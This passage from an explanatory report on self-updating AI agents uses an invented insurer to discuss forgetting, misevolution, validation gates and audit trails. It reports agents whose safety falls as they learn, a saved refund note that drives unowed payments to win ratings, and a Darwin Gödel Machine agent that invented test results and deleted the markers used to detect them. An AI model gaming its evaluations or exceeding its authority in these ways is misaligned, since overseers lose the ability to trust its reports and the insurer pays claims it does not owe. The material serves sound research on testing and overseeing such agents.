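Yang and colleagues then added a filter that passed each retrieved item to the model in full, shortened it to a general lesson or left it out. In tests with three of the agents, the filter reduced forgetting in every condition. But it lowered AutoSkill's average score on programming by 2.2 to 3.3 points, presumably because it sometimes removed useful material. The researchers' forgetting measure counts drops but not rises, so random variation inflates it. A filter that only made an agent more consistent would therefore appear to reduce forgetting.

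*Mistaken generalisation* happens when an agent draws the wrong rule from a few cases. If the handler's first five corrections in June all concerned burst pipes, the policy lookup agent might apply the $1,000 deductible to burst pipes but not to leaking roofs. If they all came on the same day, it might apply the new deductible to fire claims as well. Either rule would fit every correction the agent had seen. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents working through a series of disease studies seemed to follow coincidental patterns in the data and learned almost nothing that helped with later studies.

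Hints can make an agent seem to have learned more than it has. *AhaBench* (2026) gave models solved puzzles and then tested them on new ones. One model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, improved by 12.6 points without hints, but every model lost much of the gain it had shown with hints. Similarly, a claims agent that does well while the handler comments on every payment may do worse once she stops.

*Interference between updates* happens when two changes that work separately fail together. Suppose the policy lookup agent's script reads the date of damage from a field that the intake agent fills in. The intake agent then learns to enter the date of the customer's call, because customers often don't know when a leak began. More of its forms are now complete, and the script still calculates correctly from the date it receives, but together the two agents apply the new deductible to May leaks that customers reported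 in June. Liu, Feng and colleagues list interference between components among the reasons that improvements fail to last, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, calls interacting updates a central constraint. The PATH-Bench and SkillsBench experiments don't measure this interference because they test one agent at a time.

### The missing comparison with human maintenance

The five main benchmark studies here (*Continual Learning Bench*, *ContinualSkillBench*, *Continual Learning Exam*, *PATH-Bench* and *SkillsBench*) do not test the claim that self-updating agents scale better than human maintenance. None includes a system that skilled people maintain through a change at a known cost. Three compare learning agents with versions that retain no experience. *SkillsBench* includes human-written skills, but its tasks stay the same, so the skills never need updating. *From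 AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists other benchmarks of learning across tasks, such as AgentCL and FutureSim, so these five studies do not cover the whole field.

Such a test would have to measure the cost of mistakes as well as staff time. In the invented results above, the self-updating system saves nine hours of staff time per change, worth $900 at $100 an hour. Suppose that, once both systems have adapted, the insurer settles 50 claims under each form, and the self-updating system makes six more mistakes than the engineers' system on old claims and one fewer on new ones. If each mistake costs $500, the net five extra mistakes cost $2,500. That is more than the $900 saved, so using the engineers is cheaper.

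## How can self-updating make an agent less safe when nobody attacks it?

The extra mistakes that made the insurer's self-updating system more expensive would lower its accuracy, so anyone who measured accuracy would see them. But an agent can also get worse in ways that raise its score. This can happen without an attacker when the agent keeps what scored well and reuses it where it no longer fits.

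### From a refund to a payment rule

Suppose the insurer asks customers to rate each conversation, and its intake agent saves notes on whatever earned high ratings. In May, a billing fault charges some customers twice for the same month, and one of them writes in, furious. The intake agent sees both charges in the billing record, has the payment agent refund $90 immediately, and gets five stars. It saves the note "Refund at once when the customer is upset."

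The refund was right because the insurer owed the money, but the note doesn't mention that. In June, a customer whose kitchen leaked for three weeks gets angry on hearing that the new form may not cover the damage. The harness retrieves the note because the customer is upset, and the payment agent sends $3,000, which also earns five stars.

The note is now still in use after the billing fault has ended, and its use has spread from billing errors to insurance claims. Because of the high ratings, the orchestrator might also turn the note from a suggestion that an agent could ignore into a mandatory step that sends upset customers' claims to payment before policy lookup.

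Suppose 100 upset customers file claims in a month, and the insurer owes money to 70 of them. If customers are satisfied when they are paid and dissatisfied when they are not, satisfaction is 70% when the system checks coverage first and 100% when it pays everyone at once. The whole gain comes from 30 payments the insurer did not owe, which cost $90,000 at $3,000 each. The claims handler sees none of them because each is below her $5,000 limit.

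In their October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues describe a general pattern in which legitimate information can become unsafe when reuse gives it more persistence, scope or authority than it had in the conditions where it was valid. They also distinguish permission to store information from the authority to let it influence a decision. The insurer may be happy for its agent to remember that a customer was angry without allowing that memory to trigger a payment.

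A high usefulness score does not give an agent permission to pay a water claim before checking the policy. The insurer decides whether to allow that, and five-star ratings do not change what the policy covers. A manager could authorise immediate refunds of confirmed double charges up to $200, but that permission would not extend to leaks.

Even a separate permission check covers only the requirements somebody has built into it. Chen and colleagues present this kind of drift as a possibility and do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

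### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call self-updating *misevolution* when it deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. For three of these, they also report how well the agents did their ordinary work.

| Route | System and model | Useful work, before and after | Safe behaviour, before and after |
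|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programming problems solved: 19.9%, 31.7% | Safe responses to harmful requests: 70.5%, 63.5% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Software faults fixed: 46%, 60% | Refusals to write malicious code: 99.4%, 54.4% |
| Tools | Eight models | No figure | Later tasks handled safely: no earlier figure, 34.5% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Programming exercises solved: 81.6%, 93.3% | Refusals to write malicious code: 36.3%, 5.6% |

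Someone who judged only the useful work would have kept all three updates that have before-and-after figures. But most of the safety tests measure whether an agent carries out a harmful request, and the insurer's customers rarely ask for malicious code. A lower refusal rate is a warning sign for the insurer, but it does not measure wrong payments.

In Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks, solves them and trains on the results, which a program checks by running the code. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way, and all four gave fewer safe responses on three general safety tests than the models they started from. The self-made training tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers instead trained the 7B Coder model to imitate its own correct solutions, its safe responses fell further, to 52.25%. A plausible explanation is that the training rewarded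 solving problems and never rewarded refusing, so the models became less likely to refuse. Shao and colleagues also suspect that training pressure is the cause, but they call this experiment preliminary.

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks. After training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. It began to carry out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, but part of the rise came from greater skill. On one fraudulent website, the original agent got stuck before reaching the dangerous button, while the trained agent reached and clicked it.

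SE-Agent, an unrelated coding system with a similar name, stores strategies from past work in memory without changing the model's weights. After three rounds on 50 software problems, the share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell to barely half. The stored strategies may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt in the second test was also longer and encouraged the agent to use its experience to complete the task.

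Another memory experiment is closer to the insurer's problem. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and ratings. In one case, refunds had a 99.5% success rate and explaining the policy had a 2% success rate. When a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?", Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order.

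Without the records, none of the seven models acted unsafely. With them, they acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. In one run, an automated judge counted 14 unsafe responses out of 40 for GPT-5 and 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the models, 63 of 70 customer service responses were unsafe, compared with 22 of 70 in finance. Shao and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to disregard the record when the stakes are serious, such as a crime or a threat to someone's life. That may explain the customer service result, since an undeserved refund seems harmless by comparison.

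The records were deliberately lopsided. In the customer service cases, the instructions also defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more, so the models were partly following instructions. A business that gives its agents a satisfaction target would create a similar situation, but its records would probably be less lopsided.

Shao and colleagues also let an agent build its own record over 100 simulated customer conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact timing is unreliable, but a weekly average could easily hide such a sudden change.

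**Tools.** The agents first did a harmless task in which they could write and save a program, then a similar task where security mattered more. Across 25 such pairs, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with agents that wrote a new program for the second task, so some of these failures may only reflect how often the models write insecure code.

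The individual examples are better evidence that reuse itself can cause trouble. An agent running GPT-4.1 wrote a program that made two folders identical, as the user wanted. When a user later asked it to update one settings file on a live system, the agent chose the same program, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. In another case, a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records left ages and postal codes in medical records, where they could help identify patients.

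**Workflow.** AFlow searched for a better way to solve programming exercises and settled on making three attempts and choosing one. This looks harmless, but it can remove most refusals without any change to the model. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of the time, the three attempts are independent, and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three attempts do:

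0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 = 0.048, or 4.8%

The measured rate was 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the close match is partly luck. Still, Shao and colleagues found an example of the same mechanism, in which the final step chose the most complete piece of malicious code over two crude ones.

Simple repairs recovered some of the lost safety. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the agent fixed as many software faults as before. The same approach cut unsafe responses in the 40 written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. A safety reminder in AFlow's final step raised refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training did relatively better, bringing one Absolute Zero model from 59.5% safe responses to 62.75%, close to its original 64.0%. But people have to supply the examples for that training,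 which brings back some of the work that self-updating was supposed to save.

### Harmless experience and newer models

The SE-Agent result did not show whether the experience itself or just the longer prompt made the agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, using methods that included ReasoningBank, and then received harmful ones. In a further test, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that agents carried out.

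| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The longer prompt made almost no difference, so the content of the experience is the likely cause. Zhao and colleagues read cases where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and found that the stored experience was mostly about how to complete a task, with little about when to stop. Retrieving more of it made agents less safe, even though each item was harmless. In a minority of cases, the agent had only learned the right output format from the experience, which let it finish a task it would have failed before.

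All seven models in the study became less safe, and none returned to its starting level of safety as it kept learning. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests. The insurer could face the same trade-off, since notes about leaks it should not have paid for might prevent wrong payments but also lead the agent to reject valid claims.

Customer ratings can affect a model's weights too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which four open-weight models trained on conversations that users had rated highly. Models that learned from biased users' favourites became more dishonest than those that learned from ordinary users' favourites. Here, dishonesty means making statements under pressure that contradict what the model says when asked neutrally. The difference was smaller when models learned from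 preferences than when they simply imitated the chosen conversations.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods to see what happens after an unsafe procedure gets into a skill. They cleared everything except the saved skills before the final tasks. In 15 of the combinations, an agent later caused harm during a harmless task because it followed a saved skill. The researchers had planted the harmful tasks that produced these skills, so the result shows that unsafe procedures can persist but doesn't measure how often they arise on their own.

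Their remedy checks a skill both when the agent writes it and when the agent reuses it. In one agent, it cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed some steps that later work needed. A version that protected useful steps cut harm by 16.0 points and kept the agent's usefulness within 1.3 points of the original. Mao and colleagues ran all the agents on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

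### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

In these experiments, safety fell as a side effect of learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, also produced an agent that got around the measure of its success. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, reports that some agents had made up results for software tests they never ran and later took those results as evidence that their code worked.

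The researchers asked the system to fix this fault and scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to its code, but it did so by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results, without solving the problem. It had been told to leave those markers alone.

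A search that kept only the top scorer would have picked the wrong agent. The researchers noticed because the system records every change to every agent, so they could read the edit behind the perfect score. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming happened more often when they left it visible. Sakana AI describes this case as easy to detect. A similar edit would be harder to spot among the thousands of lines added to the agent that Weng and colleagues evolved.

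### Evidence from ordinary use

SE-Agent learned for only three rounds, AFlow for 20, and the simulated customer service agent for 100 conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran some agents for more than 800 steps and found that safety kept declining, but an insurer's agents could handle that many claims in a week. Researchers also built most of the test cases, and in the refund experiment they wrote the memories themselves. Shao and colleagues call for larger studies in realistic settings. Chen and colleagues drew on 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when an agent resumes learning after someone has repaired it.

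Documented harm from self-updating in ordinary products is rarer still. Cursor's Composer learned bad habits from real users that made it less useful but not dangerous, and engineers corrected them.

The lack of reports does not show that such harm is rare, because the people best placed to notice it may have no reason to complain. A customer who receives $3,000 for a leak that the policy excludes will probably give the insurer a five-star rating. To find the mistake, someone at the insurer would have to check small payments against the policy, even while customer satisfaction was rising.

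## How can an update be tested before it takes effect?

The note "Refund at once when the customer is upset" went straight from the intake agent's memory into use, and later ratings seemed to confirm it. The insurer could have stopped it with a *validation gate*, a series of checks that an update must pass before it affects all claims. Some self-updating systems have no gate. The framework in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) accepts any new version that runs. GPT-5.6 Sol added a way to shorten the agent's history on long tasks. This deleted customers' requests on a banking benchmark, and the agent scored lower in that run than the version it had started from.

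Even a simple check can help. In *VERSE* (2026), a system that revised its own harness without verification solved 31.8% of the test tasks, compared with 41.1% when it had a simple verification step.

### A gate in five steps

Suppose the intake agent proposes a script that reads a plumber's invoice and works out how long a leak lasted. Under the new policy form, whether the insurer pays can depend on the leak's duration.

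| Step | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate | Run the proposed version in a copy of the system that cannot send payments or letters | Decide what the agent may change at all |
| 2. Test | Run the old and new versions on held-out claims | Supply the correct answers and set the pass marks in advance |
| 3. Release to a few | Send a random 5% of claims to the new version | Choose the share, and approve the release if the stakes are high |
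| 4. Watch | Compare corrections, refusals and payments between the versions | Check a sample of results, including small payments |
| 5. Extend or roll back | Restore the old version if a measure crosses its limit | Decide unclear cases and compensate affected customers |

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) implements several of these steps for OpenClaw, an agent product that people use through chat services such as Slack. The system collects conversations that went badly and has a coding agent revise OpenClaw's code. It then replays those conversations in temporary copies of the software that cannot access users' stored data. If the results are good enough, it asks the user for permission to replace the live version. It restores the old version if the new one fails a health check.

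OpenClaw's average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round of revision. But those tasks had prompted the revision, so the result does not show whether OpenClaw got better or worse at anything else. A health check is also a weak test, because a claims system that subtracts the wrong deductible can still pass.

The held-out claims in the second step should test the new skill, old skills and safety. For the new skill, the insurer needs invoices from leaks whose duration a claims handler has already established. For old skills, it needs burst pipes, fires and claims under the old form. The safety cases should include claims where the right action is to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to the handler. The insurer should score the three groups separately, because faster service does not make up for a payment that bypasses the $5,000 approval limit.

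Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, use an exact rule for the first two kinds of test:

accept if Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

Δ_in is the change in the number of tasks passed among those whose failures the agent studied, and Δ_out is the same change for held-out tasks. An update that fixes ten studied tasks but breaks one held-out task fails the test. Held-out results improved in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. GLM-5 went from 41.1% to 77.8% on the held-out AppWorld tasks, a gain too large to be luck.

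On SWE-bench Verified, however, the same model only improved from 48.5% to 50.0%. With two attempts at each of 33 held-out tasks, that gain was one more successful attempt out of 66. The procedure also merges updates that passed separately without first testing the merged version, so two updates that interfere with each other could both take effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes need a stronger gate.

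When an update changes a model's weights, developers need to test the model's behaviour as well as screen the training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

The agent must not be able to edit the tests. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a new checking program can raise the pass rate by accepting incomplete solutions. In a similar case, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the markers that researchers used to detect invented results.

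Rollback cannot undo payments or letters already sent, so some limits have to apply beforehand. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends physical or spending limits on actions with serious consequences. During the trial, the insurer could also hold every refusal based on the new script until the handler has read it. If the results are unclear, the insurer could revise or quarantine the update, options that Chen and colleagues list alongside accepting and discarding it.

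### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the current system settles 95% of claims correctly and an update would lower that to 93%. The standard formula for the number of claims needed to detect the fall is

claims per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting apparent rises as well as falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 independent claims for each version. A fall from 95% to 85% would need only about 140.

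Someone also has to establish the right answer for every claim. If this takes a handler five minutes per claim, 2,200 claims take about 183 hours.

Running both versions on the same claims reduces the number of claims needed, because those that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If the update breaks 3% of claims and fixes 1%, for the same net fall of two points, about 780 claims are enough, which would take the handler 65 hours. The claims still have to be independent, so running 78 claims ten times each is not equivalent to running 780 different ones. A script that misreads one plumber's invoice will probably misread it every time.

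Testing for rare failures takes even more cases. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance drops to 5% after about 30,000 runs. The insurer would need that many runs without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If it saw one failure, it would need about 47,000 runs in total for the same confidence. Software can generate that many artificial claims, but the result applies to real claims only if the artificial ones resemble them.

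A limited release is much less sensitive. If the insurer handles 800 claims a week and sends 5% of them to the new version, it gets 40 trial claims a week and would need more than a year to collect 2,200. However, if the update ruins one claim in ten, there is only a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) that none of the first 40 shows the fault. If it ruins one in a hundred, the chance is 67%. A week's trial can therefore catch a serious, common fault if someone checks the results, but it will miss most small declines.

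Small declines can also add up. If the insurer ignores any loss of less than one point, ten updates could together lower performance by almost ten points. In 2021, Feng and colleagues studied this problem, called "bio-creep", in medical prediction software. To guard against it, the insurer could compare each update with both the current version and the one it originally approved.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, a later paper by several of the MOSS researchers, work out when gains on failed tasks outweigh possible losses elsewhere:

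overall gain ≥ gain from failed tasks − (1 − failure rate) × average change on other tasks

Suppose the insurer's system fails on 10% of claims. An update fixes enough of them to raise overall success by five points, before counting any effect on other claims. Tests show that results on the other 90% of claims change by at most two points on average, so the overall gain is at least 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2 points. If those results could change by six points, the gain could be as low as −0.4 points, and the insurer could not be sure that the update helped.

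In practice, the rule also has to subtract measurement error, which creates a ceiling. With a failure rate of 5%, an allowed change of two points and a total measurement error of three points, the ceiling is 100 − 0.95 × 2 − 3 = 95.1%. Above that level, the rule cannot approve even a good update, because the possible gain is smaller than the safety margin. Cai and colleagues show that a rule based on each update's own measured losses can approve updates above this ceiling. But as a system approaches perfection, the remaining gains get smaller and can take more and more testing to confirm.

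### How a test set wears out

A test that passes useless updates 5% of the time will pass about five out of 100 useless updates. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 updates are good and the test passes 80% of those. On average, it passes eight good updates and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so more than a third of the accepted updates do nothing or do harm.

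Reusing the same cases makes this worse. Suppose the insurer's 40 test claims happen to include six invoices from a plumber who always writes the date of the leak at the top. A script that looks for the date there will do well, and so will later changes that build on it. This can happen even if the agent never sees the claims, because it learns a little from each acceptance or rejection about what works on those 40. Over many rounds, its design comes to fit them better than claims in general.

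*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small language models that solved school mathematics problems while a separate model proposed edits to their instructions. The usual rule was to keep an edit if it raised the score on 40 reused problems. On 120 fresh problems, 30% to 42% of the accepted edits brought no improvement. In another experiment, where no large improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 useless edits per run, and the weakest model's score fell by 4.9 percentage points.

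Similar signs appear in larger systems. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that harnesses chosen for their validation scores brought no significant gain on fresh test tasks. *VERSE* gives its agent a summary of which validation tasks its last edit fixed or broke. This helps the agent choose its next edit, but the paper acknowledges that validation accuracy can then overstate accuracy on new tasks.

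The direct remedy is to test on new cases. Cai and colleagues require fresh reference data after every adopted update. The insurer receives new claims every week, but a handler has to settle enough of them independently to provide the right answers. The insurer could also keep one set of claims sealed and use it only a few times a year, to check whether months of apparent progress were real.

### Betting on updates and budgeting for errors

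*PACE* tests an update by placing imaginary bets. It starts with $1 and runs the old and new versions on the same problems, ignoring those where both are right or both are wrong. On each remaining problem, it bets half its money that the new version got it right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The software accepts the update if the total reaches $20.

If the update is useless, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. Each win multiplies the money by 1.5, so eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ = 25.6). With one loss, it takes ten wins. Unlike with an ordinary significance test, the software can check the total after every problem and stop early without raising the 5% risk.

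In five runs with each of two models, the method accepted only the one large improvement available, using about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. When the available gain was only 18 points, the method was more cautious, capturing 14 on average, while the usual rule captured all 18 but also accepted some useless edits. The 5% limit applies to each update separately, so ZayxShawn does not claim to control the risk over a whole run.

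A fixed *error budget* covers the whole series. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof in Schmidhuber's original idea with statistical evidence. People set the total risk of ever accepting a useless update, such as 5%, and each test spends part of it. One schedule is

risk allowed on test k = 5% / [k × (k + 1)]

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. The software locks the update and the test rules before it collects the evidence, and the agent cannot change the evaluator or the record of how much of the 5% has been used. Failed tests count too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

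Later tests need stronger evidence. The fortieth must limit the chance of passing a useless update to 0.003%, so it needs about three times as many cases as the first. Detecting a difference of two percentage points around 95% would then take roughly 6,600 claims per version instead of 2,200. An insurer with 40 proposals a day would reach the fortieth test on the first day.

In 2,000 simulated runs of a small numerical task, adopting updates after only a quick screening led to at least one useless change in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget, no run adopted a useless change, but testing took 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing each update thoroughly at a constant 5% limit also let no useless changes through and took slightly less work, so the improvement came from thorough testing rather than the budget.

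The budget made more difference in noisier simulations. It reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3.35% and 3.95% to at most 0.20%. But the systems ended up performing worse because the stricter tests also rejected useful updates. Nearly all the errors the tests prevented were changes that would have had no effect. A budget makes most sense where even one bad update would be expensive, as with the insurer's payment rules. A constant limit is probably enough for the wording of letters.

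Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first update gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 draws from a separate set of images, and the software adopted it. The second update gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.02 on a new draw from the separate set, so the software rejected it. These two decisions don't show how the method would perform over hundreds.

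*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this work at JPMorgan Chase. Its system records every decision and how much of the error budget it used. On 52 programming tasks, the system solved four more with one model and five more with another. But the part that tests harness changes against the budget took so long that Sengupta left it out of these live runs, so the gains don't show that such a gate works in practice.

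None of these methods can correct a badly chosen measure, such as the customer ratings that favoured immediate refunds.

### Forty proposals a day

If the insurer's six agents together propose 40 updates a day and a person spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 10 hours a day. The insurer built self-updating agents to save an engineer's time, but it would need more than one full-time reviewer to check their updates. Those reviewers would also get tired, like the testers who caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

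The easiest change is to run the automatic tests first, so that people review only the proposals that pass. If a quarter of the proposals pass, the review takes 2.5 hours. The figures for the other options below are invented and start from all 40 proposals.

| Approach | How it works | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk class | A person reviews only the 4 updates that can affect payments or refusals | 1 hour |
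| Batches | A person reviews 8 groups of 5 related updates, at 25 minutes per group | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Automatic approval within limits | 30 updates stay within set limits, and a person reviews the other 10 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Independent model as judge | The model approves 32 updates and sends 8 to a person | 2 hours |

Review by risk class saves the most time here, but it depends on classifying updates correctly. The update "Refund at once when the customer is upset" looked like a customer service note but led to a $3,000 payment. The insurer should classify an update by what it can influence, not by what it looks like. A program could do part of this by checking whether the payment agent uses anything the update changes.

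Batching updates saves time and may also reveal conflicts between related ones. By default, MOSS similarly collects up to eight parts of a conversation that went badly and asks for one approval of the revised system. However, four good updates can hide a bad one in the batch's average score. If the batch fails, someone has to find out which update caused the failure.

Automatic approval works well when the limits restrict the damage. Suppose the insurer lets an update change any payment by at most $200 and tries it on 40 claims. It can overpay by at most $8,000, even if every check misses the fault. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends permissions that expire, and requires an agent to have separate permission to use any tool it creates. Somebody still has to write the limits and check that many small updates don't add up to a large one. Some regulators similarly let a company get approval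 in advance for a defined range of changes.

For the insurer, spending limits are probably the best place to start because they still work when a reviewer makes a mistake. It could then keep reviewing updates that affect payments or refusals one at a time, and review most others in batches.

### Can another model judge the updates?

A model can read 40 proposals in minutes, but it shouldn't evaluate proposals it wrote. Anthropic's engineer found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently when asked to evaluate it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first, but was much easier to make sceptical. Specific questions also helped, so the insurer might ask its judge whether a rule states which policy form it applies to, instead of whether the rule is good. Even after tuning, Anthropic's evaluator missed faults in features it had not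 tested thoroughly.

A judge helps only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation-verification gap*:

gap = accuracy of the answers that the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

In one study, models produced many answers to each question and then judged them. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is easier than finding one, the largest Qwen-2 model got 8.8% right, and checking its own answers added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, so even an easy check requires some ability. On factual questions, the largest model was right 41.5% of the time, and checking added less than half a point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't tell whether an answer about it is right.

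When models trained repeatedly on answers they had approved themselves, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. A stronger judge increased the gap, but a stronger producer reduced it because its mistakes were harder to detect. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far better at checking. But to check a deductible, the insurer's judge still needs the new policy form, and to check how long a leak lasted, it needs evidence of when the leak began. Without that information, a second model can only guess too.

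Current models also make occasional mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and the chance of getting a whole group right four times in a row averaged 85.8%. The researchers picked questions that some model had already failed, so these figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions. Still, a judge that was right 97% of the time and reviewed 40 proposals a day would make about one mistake daily.

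Asking the judge again would correct only some of these mistakes. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model's failures cluster on particular questions, where a second try doesn't help. Different companies' models also fail on some of the same questions, and 15 of the 18 models failed the same spatial question. If two judges each miss 10% of bad updates independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same updates, they still miss 10%. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the insurer should be especially careful about letting a model approve updates that involve interpreting photographs of damage.

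Judges do better when they have the correct answer. Kelly and colleagues used a language model with reference answers to grade the exam. Another model audited the answers marked wrong and found that only 3% might have been acceptable. The audit did not cover answers marked right, so it would have missed any wrong answers that the judge accepted.

The insurer can measure how lenient its judge is by planting bad updates among the real ones. If the judge catches all 60 of 60 independent planted updates, the insurer can be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 5% of bad updates like those. People should write at least some of the planted updates, such as a rule that saves money by refusing valid claims, because a model might not think of the same faults it would overlook as a judge.

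## What records would show what changed, and why?

Some bad updates will get past the insurer's tests and its judge, and the refund note took effect before the insurer had either. Suppose an employee checks a sample of small payments in October and finds that the system paid $3,000 on 18 June for a kitchen leak the policy excluded. The log lists every action. It shows that the customer complained, the intake agent called the payment agent, and the payment agent sent the money, and that no agent looked up the policy.

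If the system had stayed the same, an engineer could rerun the claim, change one detail at a time and find that the mistake disappears when the customer is polite. But if the insurer has accepted ten updates a day, about 1,200 changes separate June's agents from October's. The current system might refuse the claim because someone fixed the fault, or because an unrelated rule happens to block it. It might also pay the claim for a reason that did not exist in June.

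### What to save with each update

To explain the payment, an auditor needs a record of every update as well as every action. The record for the refund note could look like this.

| What to save | Record for the refund note |
|---|---|
| The versions before and after | The intake agent on 14 May, with and without the note, both in a form that still runs |
| The experience that prompted the update | A conversation about a double charge, the $90 refund and the five-star rating |
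| The test results | None, because the insurer had no validation gate in May |
| Who or what approved it | The intake agent itself, using its permission to write notes |
| Every later rule or skill derived from it | A mandatory step, a script and a letter template |

To rerun a saved version, the engineer needs the model and the harness as well as the notes. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the engineer can read the input the model received but can't see how it would respond. Even with the complete version, the engineer should run the claim several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

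Chen and colleagues would also record which evaluator scored the update, since a score can rise because the criterion changed. If the insurer replaced customer ratings with the handler's corrections in July, it could not compare June's scores with August's. Chen and colleagues would keep the rejected candidates too. If the intake agent had also proposed "Refund confirmed double charges at once", but the system chose the broader note because it was expected to bring more five-star ratings, the fault would be in how the system chose between updates.

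They propose a measure of whether an agent learns only from its successes:

negative-evidence coverage = refusals, failures and corrections kept or consulted / all those observed

If the intake agent had seen 20 conversations in which the insurer rightly refused an upset customer, and consulted none of them, its coverage would be 0 / 20 = 0. If it had never seen a refusal, the measure would be undefined, and the insurer would need to supply examples. Researchers do not yet use this proposed measure as a standard.

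Some of this information can prevent mistakes while the system runs. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a system labelled each memory with the authority it carried. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, and success on authorised tasks barely changed. A label limiting the refund note to double charges could have stopped the $3,000 payment, if the label was correct.

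### One wrong payment, traced in both directions

Suppose the insurer's system links each entry to its source. The auditor follows the links from the payment to the refund note, then to the conversation on 14 May. The conversation shows that the refund was for a double charge, a reason not recorded in the note.

The auditor then follows the links forward from the note.

| Date | What the system added | What it came from |
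|---|---|---|
| 1 July | A mandatory step that sends upset customers' claims to payment before policy lookup | The refund note and the ratings that followed it |
| 20 July | A script that scores how upset a message sounds | The mandatory step |
| 3 August | A letter template that leaves out the paragraph on exclusions | The mandatory step |

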